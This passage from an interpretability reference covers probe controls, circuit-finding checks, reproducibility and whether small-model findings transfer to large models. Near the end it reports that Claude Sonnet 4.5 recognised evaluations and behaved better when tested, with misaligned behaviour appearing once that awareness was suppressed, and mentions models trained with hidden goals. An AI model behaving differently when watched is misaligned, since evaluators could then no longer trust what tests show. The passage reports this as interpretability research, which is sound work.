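Training included weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours the mechanism that stores less. The change happened sooner with stronger weight decay, as this explanation predicts, and also with more two-step questions per fact. With 18 per fact, the model reached 96.7% on unseen combinations before its training accuracy had peaked, so a long delay isn't inevitable.

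A logit lens result does not show whether a model is still memorising. Ye and colleagues read the correct intermediate entity from layer 5 in 92.1% of cases while their model was still memorising. They then moved the layer-5 vector into a different question. If the model used this vector, its answer should have changed to match the moved entity, but this almost never happened until the model had learned to generalise.

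The attention rule explains why the entity is readable so early. In "Ada, teacher, birthplace", the "teacher" position can't receive information from "birthplace", so its vector is the same as in the single fact "Ada, teacher". The network has learned to output "Ben" at that position, so the lens decodes "Ben" there whether or not later layers use it.

A sudden late rise in accuracy doesn't identify the mechanism either. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, which lets them use one copy of each fact for both reasoning steps. In one experiment, the researchers added training questions that used the held-out facts in the second step. The accuracy curve looked like grokking, but the logit lens didn't show the intermediate entity in the middle layers, even when the answer was right. The paper calls this "fake" grokking.

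Their second test matters more, because the lens could have missed an entity stored in another format. They taught the models 2,000 new facts. Models with the expected circuit could use a new fact as the first step of a question but not the second. The "fake grokked" models memorised the new facts but didn't learn to combine them with old ones.

Training for too long can also lower accuracy. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) designed small looped transformers that pass the intermediate entity to a second loop as a token embedding. When trained only to predict answers, the best versions learned to combine held-out facts and stayed at 96–100% accuracy. When one of these versions had to predict every token, as language models do in pretraining, accuracy peaked at 89–98% in four of six seeds and then declined. The other two peaked at about 50%. By the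 end of training, accuracy ranged from 14% to 86%.

During the decline, the model still recalled both facts it needed, so a test on single facts would not have detected the problem. Zhang and Chen traced the decline to the second step. Adjusting the training targets raised the average peak from 78% to 93% but did not prevent the decline.

These models all started from random weights, and most GPT-2 studies fine-tune for a much shorter time. But fine-tuned models can also keep changing. In Chhabra and colleagues' GPT-2, newly recruited heads mattered much less after 100 passes through the data than after 3. Researchers can control for this by saving checkpoints throughout training, including well after accuracy levels off, and repeating the main intervention on several of them.

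### A probe that learns the task itself

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) estimated how much a probe can learn on its own by training the same kind of probe on meaningless labels. They tested part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an older language model. In the control task, each word gets one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

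*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate. But the large MLP memorises arbitrary tags almost as well as it identifies parts of speech, so its score is weak evidence about ELMo's representations. Using a smaller hidden layer helped consistently, but dropout, a common way to restrain probes, did not.

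Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's lead in accuracy may arise because word identities are easier to read there.

Suppose a probe for the list task predicts whether the number at each position is the smallest so far. For the list 41, 7, 88, 23, 60, the labels are yes, yes, no, no, no. In a control task, each number gets a random yes or no and keeps that label in every list. If the probe does well on both tasks, the researcher needs a simpler probe.

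Even a selective probe could get many of the real labels right from the number alone, because 7 is usually the smallest so far and 88 rarely is. A second probe, trained only on the input embeddings, would measure how many labels can be predicted this way. The original probe must do clearly better for its result to support the claim that the network compares the numbers.

Other researchers have criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels don't resemble natural language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that selectivity gave a misleading ranking of its method, which reads a property by prompting the language model. The method scored 74.48% on a control task and would have ranked as the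 least selective probe, although the paper's other tests supported the opposite conclusion. A high control score doesn't have to come from the probe's capacity, because the representation already contains each word's identity.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the representation, instead of accuracy alone. A probe that needs a lot of memorisation then scores badly even if it ends up accurate.

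Researchers still use control tasks, with labels adapted to what a probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B predict whether patching in a vector from a written chain of thought will lead to a successful answer. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. The study therefore shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average difference in AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. Studies of fine-tuned GPT-2 could use the same control, since latent tokens and list entries also have fixed positions.

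### A tool that finds structure in an untrained network

Control tasks test the probe. To test a whole method of analysis, researchers can apply it to a network with random weights, as Hou and colleagues did for their attention probe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder expresses each of a network's internal vectors as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers interpret an entry by looking at the texts that activate it, and they often use another language model to propose a description and score how well it fits.

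Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on ordinary transformers and on transformers with random weights. Automated interpretability scores and the usual measures of autoencoder quality were similar for both. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so these scores alone can't show that a dictionary entry reflects something the network has learned.

A likely reason is that random layers still preserve much of the input. An entry that responds only to the word "teacher" is easy to describe, but that word was already in the input. Some entries found in a trained network may still represent things that no random network computes, and researchers can look for these by testing whether changing an entry has the predicted effect on the answer.

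An untrained baseline is easy to beat, as with Hou and colleagues' probe, so researchers should also compare against a pretrained GPT-2 and a copy fine-tuned on a different list task.

### A tool that misses a known answer

Researchers usually don't know the true mechanism of a trained network, so they can't easily tell when a method has missed part of it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Tracr* with the compiler that Jain and colleagues later used for some of their models. The researcher writes a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention and MLPs can do, and the compiler sets the weights without training.

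One such program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input x, a, c, x, the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network first uses an MLP to mark every x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. An attention head then averages these marks over all positions so far. A method for finding circuits should identify that MLP, that head and the connection between them.

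Conmy and colleagues (2023) used compiled programs to check ACDC, a method that removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. ACDC recovered the circuits of two programs, which shows that the method can work. But compiled networks are unusually easy to analyse because each variable has its own place in the residual stream and most weights are zero. In a trained network, several variables can share directions, and unrelated components add noise.

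*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides more realistic test cases. Its networks learn their weights by gradient descent, but the training also determines which part of the network performs each step of a known program. To make a particular head compute the smallest number in a list, for example, a researcher would run the network on two lists and replace the head's output in the first run with its output from the second. Training then rewards the network for giving the answer the program would give for the first list if it used the smallest number from the second.

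This alone wouldn't stop the network from keeping a second copy elsewhere, so Gupta and colleagues also swap the outputs of components outside the intended circuit and train the network to give the same answer as before. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary trained model than compiled weights do, and the circuit is still known.

In a comparison on these networks, ACDC found the circuits more accurately than basic edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the effect of each patch from gradients. A refined version of edge attribution patching came closer to ACDC's accuracy. Researchers who rely on gradient estimates for a fine-tuned GPT-2 can check the most important connections by patching them directly.

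A method that finds a known circuit may still miss an unknown one in a fine-tuned GPT-2, which is larger and may spread a step over many components. Failure on the known circuit is more informative, because if a method can't find a circuit that researchers deliberately built, its failure to find one in GPT-2 is very weak evidence that none exists.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even a method that works perfectly may find more than one explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to mechanisms, using networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough to check every candidate explanation.

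One of these functions is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute it:

*(A or B) and not (A and B)*

*(A and not B) or (B and not A)*

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in a single small network trained on XOR, each of which reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as a set of logical operations in more than 500 ways. They also started with candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that matched them under intervention. More than one algorithm matched, and the same algorithm could match in several places.

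Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss one reply, which is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If it correctly predicts what the network will do on new inputs and under new interventions, a researcher can use it to control the network. This is reasonable for practical purposes, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which explanation is true, such as whether GPT-2 sorts a list or finds the smallest number first.

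The counts also come from tiny networks with very simple tasks. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, which provide little evidence to separate the candidates. A list task has a huge number of possible inputs and many more intermediate values to test. But larger networks also contain many more possible circuits, so the problem may not be smaller in GPT-2.

Another response is to require a simple relationship between the algorithm and the network's internal values. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why some such limit is necessary by proving that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, such a mapping perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for identifying indirect objects. The models couldn't do the task, so the match came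 from the mapping, as can happen with an overly powerful probe.

Researchers can rule out some explanations by running tests for which the explanations predict different results. In Li and colleagues' patching experiments, only pairs with opposite parities could distinguish between the two permutation algorithms. More pairs with the same parity would have made both explanations look stronger without helping researchers choose between them.

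### Results that do not reproduce

The controls so far assume that the experiment did what the researchers say it did. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) checked this by running the code for 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 from repositories written by people. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion without enough evidence.

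Many failures were technical, such as missing packages or code that no longer worked with its software library, and don't show that a finding is false. The criteria were also strict, since Bai and colleagues ran their automated evaluation three times and counted an item as failed if it failed any of them. Two thirds of the sample came from AI agents, so the figures don't give a failure rate for published papers.

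Some failures did affect results. One report gave a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, while the repeated experiments gave 0.72. The second figure is better, but a reader can't tell from the two figures that the original analysis used only some of the examples. An evaluator that could read only the written report agreed with human experts much less often than one that could run the code. A GPT-2 study needs little computing power, so others can repeat the entire experiment if the data generator, seeds and checkpoints are published.

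### A design for one GPT-2 study

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes GPT-2 to find the second smallest number in a list, then claims that a group of heads in the lower layers writes the smallest number to the last position and that the upper layers pick the smallest number larger than it. On the list 41, 7, 88, 23, 60, the heads would write 7 and the upper layers would pick 23.

The number of seeds matters because Li and colleagues' GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between two algorithms. With an even split, three seeds would all produce the same algorithm a quarter of the time, and a researcher might think it was the only one. With ten seeds, this would happen about 0.2% of the time. The seeds should change the order of the training data as well as any random starting weights.

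The shortcut test uses lists of numbers between 50 and 100. A network that outputs the number closest to 10 would always give the smallest number on these lists, which is the wrong answer. In a separate test, the researcher excludes from training every list whose two smallest numbers are one of certain pairs, such as 7 and 23, and then tests the model on lists with those pairs.

Some results would refute only part of the claim. For example, if a GPT-2 trained from scratch develops the same mechanism, the description of the mechanism can still be right, but pretraining isn't needed to explain it. The researcher should decide before the experiment how large each difference must be to support the claim, because almost any result can look supportive afterwards.

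| Threat | Control | Result that would sink the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses a shortcut | Lists from 50 to 100, and held-out pairs of smallest numbers | Accuracy falls to what the shortcut would give |
| The mechanism is temporary | Repeat the main patching test at checkpoints before and long after accuracy levels off | The effect appears only briefly |
| The mechanism is an accident of one run | Ten seeds with different data orders | Most accurate models don't show it |
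| Pretraining isn't responsible | The same GPT-2 trained from scratch to similar accuracy | It develops the same mechanism (sinks only the claim about pretraining) |
| Fine-tuning left a general trace | Pretrained GPT-2, and ordinary sentences run through both models | The same difference appears on ordinary sentences |
| The probe learns the task | Random labels, and a probe on the input embeddings alone | The original probe does no better |
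| The tool finds structure anywhere | Untrained GPT-2, and a GPT-2 fine-tuned to find the largest number | Either one gives similar scores for the smallest number |
| The tool misses circuits | A network trained to contain the proposed procedure in known heads | The tool doesn't find those heads |
| The heads aren't needed | Ablate them, and compare with random groups of heads of the same size | Accuracy falls no more than for the random groups |
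| Another algorithm fits | Replace the stored 7 with a stored 30 from another list | The answer stays at 23 instead of changing to 41, with no second copy of the 7 to explain it |
| The result doesn't reproduce | Another person reruns the published code with new seeds | The main effect disappears |

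## How the findings compare with those from large pretrained models

In most of the studies described so far, researchers trained a model on a task and then explained how it performed that task. Researchers can also leave a pretrained model unchanged, choose a narrow set of prompts that it already answers well, and look for the circuit behind those answers. Any circuit they find must come from pretraining rather than fine-tuning, but they don't control the training data. GPT-2 learned from web pages, not from examples generated by a program, so nobody can list the regularities it might have picked up.

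### Circuits in pretrained GPT-2

The best-known example is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which Chhabra and colleagues later tracked through fine-tuning. Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They worked backward from the output and used patching to find the heads that directly raise the score of the right name, then the earlier heads that influence those, and so on. The circuit they found contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

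To measure how much these heads explain, they replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages. The right name's lead over the repeated one was 3.56 in the whole model and 3.10 with only the circuit running normally, or 87% of the original. However, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that scores like this can change a lot with small choices in the procedure, such as which values replace the removed ones.

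Removing the name mover heads, which copy the answer to the output, lowered the lead by only about 5%, because backup heads took over. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* lists this self-repair among the surprises researchers have found in these models. Some models also contain several independent groups of components that do exactly the same thing, or use different procedures for variations of one task.

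In *How Does GPT-2 Compute Greater-Than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. The model gives most of its probability to such numbers. Attention heads in the middle layers carry the 32 to the last position, and MLPs in the last few layers raise the scores of larger numbers. These heads and MLPs form a circuit that reproduced nearly 90% of the model's performance.

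Hanna and colleagues also tried other wordings. The same circuit worked for price ranges, but it was also active when the prompt gave the year a war ended and asked when it started. GPT-2 wrongly preferred larger numbers there too. The researchers would have missed this if they had tested only their original template.

Researchers found both circuits when GPT-2 small was close to the limit of what they could analyse in this way. They now use the circuits partly to test new tools. Goodfire tried out Anthropic's newer tracing method on GPT-2 small in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, using the greater-than task because earlier work had already partly explained the mechanism.

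### Do the same circuits appear in larger models?

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, using the many checkpoints saved during pretraining. The tasks included indirect object identification and greater-than comparison. Models of different sizes acquired these abilities after training on similar amounts of text, and the types of attention head responsible for them appeared at around the same time.

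During training, a head could lose its function and another head could take it over, yet the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. A finding such as "some heads copy the remaining name" may therefore apply to many models, even though a list of the specific head numbers is valid for only one checkpoint of one model.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, also found the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 medium, the next size up. They compared it with the circuit for a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and names the colour of one of them. About 78% of the heads were the same. When they made four middle-layer heads behave as they do in the indirect-object task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is strong evidence that the account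 of the heads was right, since it predicted how to repair a different behaviour.

The largest early test was *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which examined how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. Patching and related tools still worked at that size, and the researchers used them to find a small set of heads that pick out the letter of the right answer. They proposed that these heads use the answer's place in the list. This was only partly right, because it explained much less of the heads' behaviour when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

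The Pythia and GPT-2 medium studies cover tasks that small models can do at least some of the time. The Chinchilla study used a harder task, but much smaller models answer its multiple-choice questions at about chance, so there was no small-model circuit to compare with. These studies therefore can't show whether large models solve harder problems with the components that small models use or with new ones.

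### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applied a different method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. Anthropic had trained the model as an assistant after pretraining, but nobody fine-tuned it for the study.

The method starts with a learned dictionary of features, similar to the entries in a sparse autoencoder. A feature might respond to mentions of Texas, or to numbers that end in 6. The dictionary stands in for the model's MLPs, and a feature in one layer can write to every later layer. For a given prompt, the researchers hold the attention weights fixed. The influence of one feature on another is then a simple product:

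*influence of A on B = activation of A × weight of the path from A to B*

An attribution graph shows the active features and how they influence each other and the output. The researchers remove the weakest connections and group similar features by hand. Because the graph describes the stand-in model rather than Claude itself, and includes error terms for everything the dictionary misses, they test its predictions by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

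In one example, Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude's output changed to "Sacramento". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so Claude uses both two-step recall and a learned association for this prompt.

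The first path resembles the one that Wang, Yue and colleagues found in their eight-layer network, which they trained from scratch on artificial facts. That network also stores the intermediate entity before looking up the second fact. Even its characteristic failure has a counterpart in large models. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied two-step questions in pretrained Llama and Pythia models. Some wrong answers seemed to occur because the model identified the intermediate entity too late, when the remaining layers could no longer look up the second fact. They took a vector from a later layer and inserted it at an earlier one, giving the model more layers to work with. In the best case, this corrected more than half of the wrong answers. (They counted a question as corrected if any choice of layers worked, which makes success easier.)

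The order of the steps in a small network trained only on invented facts matches the order in models trained on a large share of the web more closely than one might expect. The match is limited to that order, though, and the small network shows no sign of a direct path like the one from Dallas to Austin in large models. That path probably arises because the two cities often occur together in ordinary text.

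Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are the successes. The graphs also do not explain why a head attends where it does, because the attention weights are fixed in advance. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, says that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. It takes a person several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

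### Addition as a test of transfer

Researchers have explained how enough models add numbers to compare a fine-tuned GPT-2 with much larger models. The fine-tuned GPT-2-XL used Fourier features to combine a sum's approximate size with its remainders.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix gives a more detailed picture of how pretrained models store numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning, and describe each number from 0 to 99 by nine values:

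*n, and cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100*

The first value grows steadily with n, while the others trace circles. To test this description, they rebuilt the model's vector for a number from the nine values alone and patched it into another run. In GPT-J, this recovered much of the effect of patching the whole vector. They propose that the model adds by rotating one number's position on each circle by the other number's angle, like moving the hand of a clock. They didn't work out exactly how the MLPs perform the rotation, and the account fits Llama less well than GPT-J.

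*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and several other pretrained models, and traced arithmetic to about 1.5% of the neurons in each layer. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180 or an even operand. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer scores highest because it fits the most patterns. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". Removing the neurons whose patterns applied to a particular problem hurt accuracy on that problem much more than removing the same number of other important neurons.

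Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=". One set of features estimates that the sum is around 92. Another responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which must give a number ending in 5. Together they yield 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

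| Model | Training for the task | Proposed account | Main intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | Fine-tuned on addition | Waves for size and remainders | Removing long or short waves |
| GPT-J | None | Rotation on a helix | Patching in a rebuilt helix |
| Llama 3 8B | None | Many neurons with simple patterns | Removing the neurons that fit a problem |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | None | Rough size plus last digit | Suppressing or replacing features |

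Despite their different names, the accounts all combine information about a number's approximate size with information about its remainder or last digit. A neuron that responds to even numbers carries the same information as a wave with a period of 2, and a set of neurons that each cover a different range can serve the same function as a long wave. The disagreement is therefore partly about vocabulary. The accounts also differ on whether the neurons together carry out a single rotation or follow a loose collection of rules. These two views predict different results for a number that the model had rarely seen in sums, because a general rotation should still work there, while a collection of rules would fail if the relevant rule were missing.

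Some details of the GPT-2 findings don't hold in the large pretrained models. In the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, attention mainly supplied the remainders and the MLPs mainly supplied the size. In the large pretrained models, attention heads mostly carry the two operands to the last position, where MLPs do the arithmetic. A researcher who had studied only GPT-2 could have predicted that Claude would contain both kinds of information, but not where to find them.

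Pretraining seems to matter for this agreement, probably because all four models in the table learned about numbers from ordinary text. The GPT-2-XL trained from scratch on the same questions only approximated the sum and would have been a poor guide to Claude. GPT-J uses the same tokenizer as GPT-2, so its similarity to the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL is weaker evidence of a general mechanism than the similarity between that model and Claude.

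### Reading large models in 2026

Researchers have also begun using language models to describe internal values in words. Barez and colleagues cover several such methods, including LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about these values. Researchers can ask the model open questions and may learn something they hadn't thought of, whereas with a probe they have to decide in advance which quantity to look for.

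The describing model's answers need checking because, as Yogesh warns in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, it can make up thoughts that the other model never had. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on lists, a researcher could check a description against the known smallest number. This is difficult for a frontier model's reasons for a decision, because there is no known answer to check against. Researchers could test the describing model on synthetic tasks before relying on it, much as they use compiled networks to test methods for finding circuits.

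Longer outputs also make it harder to use tools that explain one token at a time. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each one is randomly sampled and affects every token after it. Barez and colleagues write that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow.

### The case for training a small model on the task

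In a 2023 exchange on the Alignment Forum, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that interpreting real models on narrow sets of prompts was much better than training a small model on the same narrow data and interpreting that. The main example was the indirect-object task. The researcher had read a large amount of web text of the kind GPT-2 learned from, and thought that sentences like those in the task were of little importance to the model.

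Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that he might prefer the toy model. His reason was superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so many features share the same components. On a narrow set of prompts, only a few of those features are active. A neuron that looks like part of an arithmetic circuit on those prompts may do something else on other text.

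In the early days of Anthropic, Olah looked at how language models do arithmetic, in what he describes as a casual investigation. When he used only arithmetic expressions, he saw clear patterns immediately, but his explanation no longer held when he returned to the full range of training text. The components he had identified were also doing other things, which were often their main function. He was less worried that his explanation was incomplete than that it was misleading.

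A model trained only on the task doesn't have this problem, because the researcher can examine it on everything it was trained to do. Olah says an explanation of such a model is therefore likely to be more accurate. The drawback, he adds, is that nobody knows how well the model's features and circuits represent those of a larger one.

Researchers can misinterpret even small models, though. Olah and his colleagues analysed induction heads in a two-layer model. These heads continue repeated text, so after "Harry Potter" has occurred once, a second "Harry" leads the model to predict "Potter". Olah later acknowledged that they had misunderstood the heads in that particular model because of a bug in a software library he had written.

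Defenders of small systems also compare them with laboratory organisms. Mendel worked out rules of heredity from peas, whose traits he could isolate, cross and count. Cancer researchers test drugs on mice, though many drugs that cure mice fail in people. One defender argues in a 2026 commentary that small transformers and artificial tasks should play the same role in machine learning. Researchers know the target computation and can sometimes trace the learned one completely, then ask which principles also hold in larger models. On this view, a result from a small network is a complete result about small networks, and reviewers are wrong to dismiss it on the grounds that nobody has yet shown that it holds for large ones.

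Others also give practical reasons for studying toy problems. Toy problems cost little, so more people can work on them and try methods that are not yet good enough to justify a large experiment. Toy problems also isolate one difficulty at a time, and researchers can discard the solutions that don't scale.

The record of early toy models supports this view to some extent. Neel Nanda, who now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discussed several of these studies in an interview with Daniel Filan (2023). In one of them, he and his colleagues trained a one-layer transformer from scratch on addition modulo 113 and worked out its algorithm almost completely. The network represents each number as positions on circles and combines them with a standard identity:

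*cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)*

Kantamneni and Tegmark later found evidence of the same kind of computation in GPT-J. Without the toy model, they might not have known what to look for. Researchers similarly studied induction heads first in two-layer models without MLPs and then in models with billions of parameters, although the evidence for what the heads do in the largest models is mostly correlational.

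### The case for working on current models

Nanda's main complaint about toy models is that some researchers don't check their findings against real language models. In an earlier interview, he described researchers who write detailed proposals about toy models but never plan to test whether real models do the same thing, which he called a crucial mistake. This objection is compatible with using toy models to generate hypotheses, provided researchers then test them on real models.

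In July 2025, Nanda told Rob Wiblin that he had moved away from the hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models, but that partial understanding could still be useful if researchers combined it with other safety methods. That December, Nanda (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team would shift to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measure progress by proxy tasks.

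A proxy task is an objective test on a current model that stands in for a goal researchers can't yet test. The team's leading example comes from Anthropic. Tests for misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a rate of 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers measured the difference between its internal values on a prompt that described a test and on one that described real use, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers did this without identifying a circuit, and they couldn't have done it with GPT-2, because GPT-2 doesn't recognise evaluations.

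The team's experience with sparse autoencoders supports the same conclusion. For the first half of 2024, they tried to make the autoencoders reconstruct a model's internal values more accurately. Nanda says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he learned little from this. They learned much more once they tried to use the autoencoders for something. The method was good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simple probes and steering vectors worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

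*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explicitly excludes GPT-2 small from its list of promising settings for exploration, along with toy models and models deliberately trained to misbehave. It argues that these are so artificial, and so far from frontier models, that a researcher can easily spend months on quirks that won't generalise. The post accepts that projects on such models can be great, but holds them to a higher standard. In the discussion that followed, one author added that an artificial model designed to test one specific phenomenon may well do so, but that researchers shouldn't expect to discover useful things by exploring it freely.

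Critics outside the team have gone further, and blame toy problems and hand-picked tasks for what they see as the field's slow progress. Yogesh instead criticizes the new approach. He thinks that measuring interpretability by proxy tasks confuses understanding the model with improving the metric, and that researchers should commit to one or the other. The sparse autoencoder results give this some support, because a simple vector can outperform other methods on a proxy task without explaining anything. Nanda's team would reply that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one of their examples, some researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden goal, and others try to discover it.

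### Where the two sides disagree

The disagreement about transfer is smaller than it appears. The analogy with mice already includes the check that Nanda asks for, since nobody approves a drug for people based on mouse experiments alone. Descriptions of an algorithm have often carried over to large models, as with two-step recall and the mix of size and last digit in addition. The particular heads and the division of work between attention and MLPs have carried over less well. But researchers chose these cases to follow up, often because a match seemed likely, and nobody has counted how many findings from small models fail in large ones.

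For a systematic test, researchers would choose a fixed set of published mechanisms, state in advance what each predicts for a larger model, and report every result. For Li and colleagues' permutation models, for example, they could check whether a current open model that tracks swapped objects gives wrong answers that also have the wrong parity.

Olah's worry about narrow prompts can also be tested empirically, and newer tools have made this easier. Lindsey and colleagues looked at where Claude's addition features are active in ordinary text. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in a reference to a scientific journal, where Claude had to work out the year of publication from the volume number. The reference contains no plus sign, but working out the year requires such a sum. On this evidence, the feature does represent addition. Olah, a co-author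 of the study, had suspected in 2023 that arithmetic had a neat explanation but that researchers would have to deal with superposition first.

Fine-tuning GPT-2 on an artificial task doesn't remove the worry, because the model's components retain what they learned from web text. A head that seems to rank numbers might mainly match opening and closing quotation marks in English, and might still do so after a short period of fine-tuning. Olah's argument for toy models therefore applies fully only to models trained from scratch. A researcher who only wants to explain the model's answers on lists can ignore what the head does with quotation marks, but would need to account for that behavior before calling it "the ranking head".

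The purpose of the research is the hardest part of the dispute to settle by experiment. Nanda's team mainly wants artificial general intelligence to go well, and wants results within about ten years. Researchers who share those priorities have to weigh a study of how GPT-2 sorts numbers against work on models that may deceive their users. But GPT-2 is a reasonable place to start for someone who wants to know how neural networks learn algorithms. The team accepts that its framing matters less for that aim, though it still wants researchers to check their insights against objective tests.

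Olah instead wants to know whether a model will be safe on inputs unlike those researchers have tested. An explanation that holds only on narrow prompts doesn't help much with that, which is a reason to want a fairly complete account of a mechanism. Nanda's team, however, points to cases in which partial understanding was enough.

Findings from fine-tuned GPT-2 and from large pretrained models are most alike in what they show about methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that when a model is very different from future systems, most findings about it matter because they show which research methods work. Synthetic tasks suit this purpose because researchers can check a method's answer against the truth. A low probing score for LLaMA on ProofWriter was hard to interpret because no such check was available.

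### The designs compared by criterion

The table compares the main ways to study a mechanism. The middle column is the method this reference is about.

| Criterion | Small model trained from scratch | GPT-2 fine-tuned on a synthetic task | Large pretrained model on narrow prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | Right answer and at least one correct procedure | The same | Often the right answer, but not what training rewarded |
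| Completeness of explanation | Sometimes nearly complete | Usually partial | Partial, and satisfying for about a quarter of prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Cost of repetition | Low for the entire training | Low for fine-tuning, high for pretraining | Low for new prompts on open models, very high for training |
| Realism | Artificial data and often a tiny network | Real pretraining, artificial task | Real training, but short and selected prompts |
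| Relevance to current systems | Indirect, through hypotheses and tests of methods | Indirect, and somewhat closer if the mechanism uses pretrained components | Direct for the model studied, but later models may differ |

Fine-tuning GPT-2 with ten seeds produces ten runs that all start from the same pretrained weights. If the mechanism depends on a chance feature of OpenAI's original training run, all ten will share that feature, whereas training from scratch with a new seed repeats the whole process. Stanford's Mistral project has released several GPT-2-sized models pretrained with different seeds, so researchers can check for this dependence with little extra compute by fine-tuning those models.

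The studies also differ in who can repeat them. Anyone with a single graphics card can repeat most experiments on GPT-2 small, but only Anthropic can examine the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outside researchers can apply the tracing method used on Claude to open models, as Goodfire did, but they can't check the published graphs of Claude.
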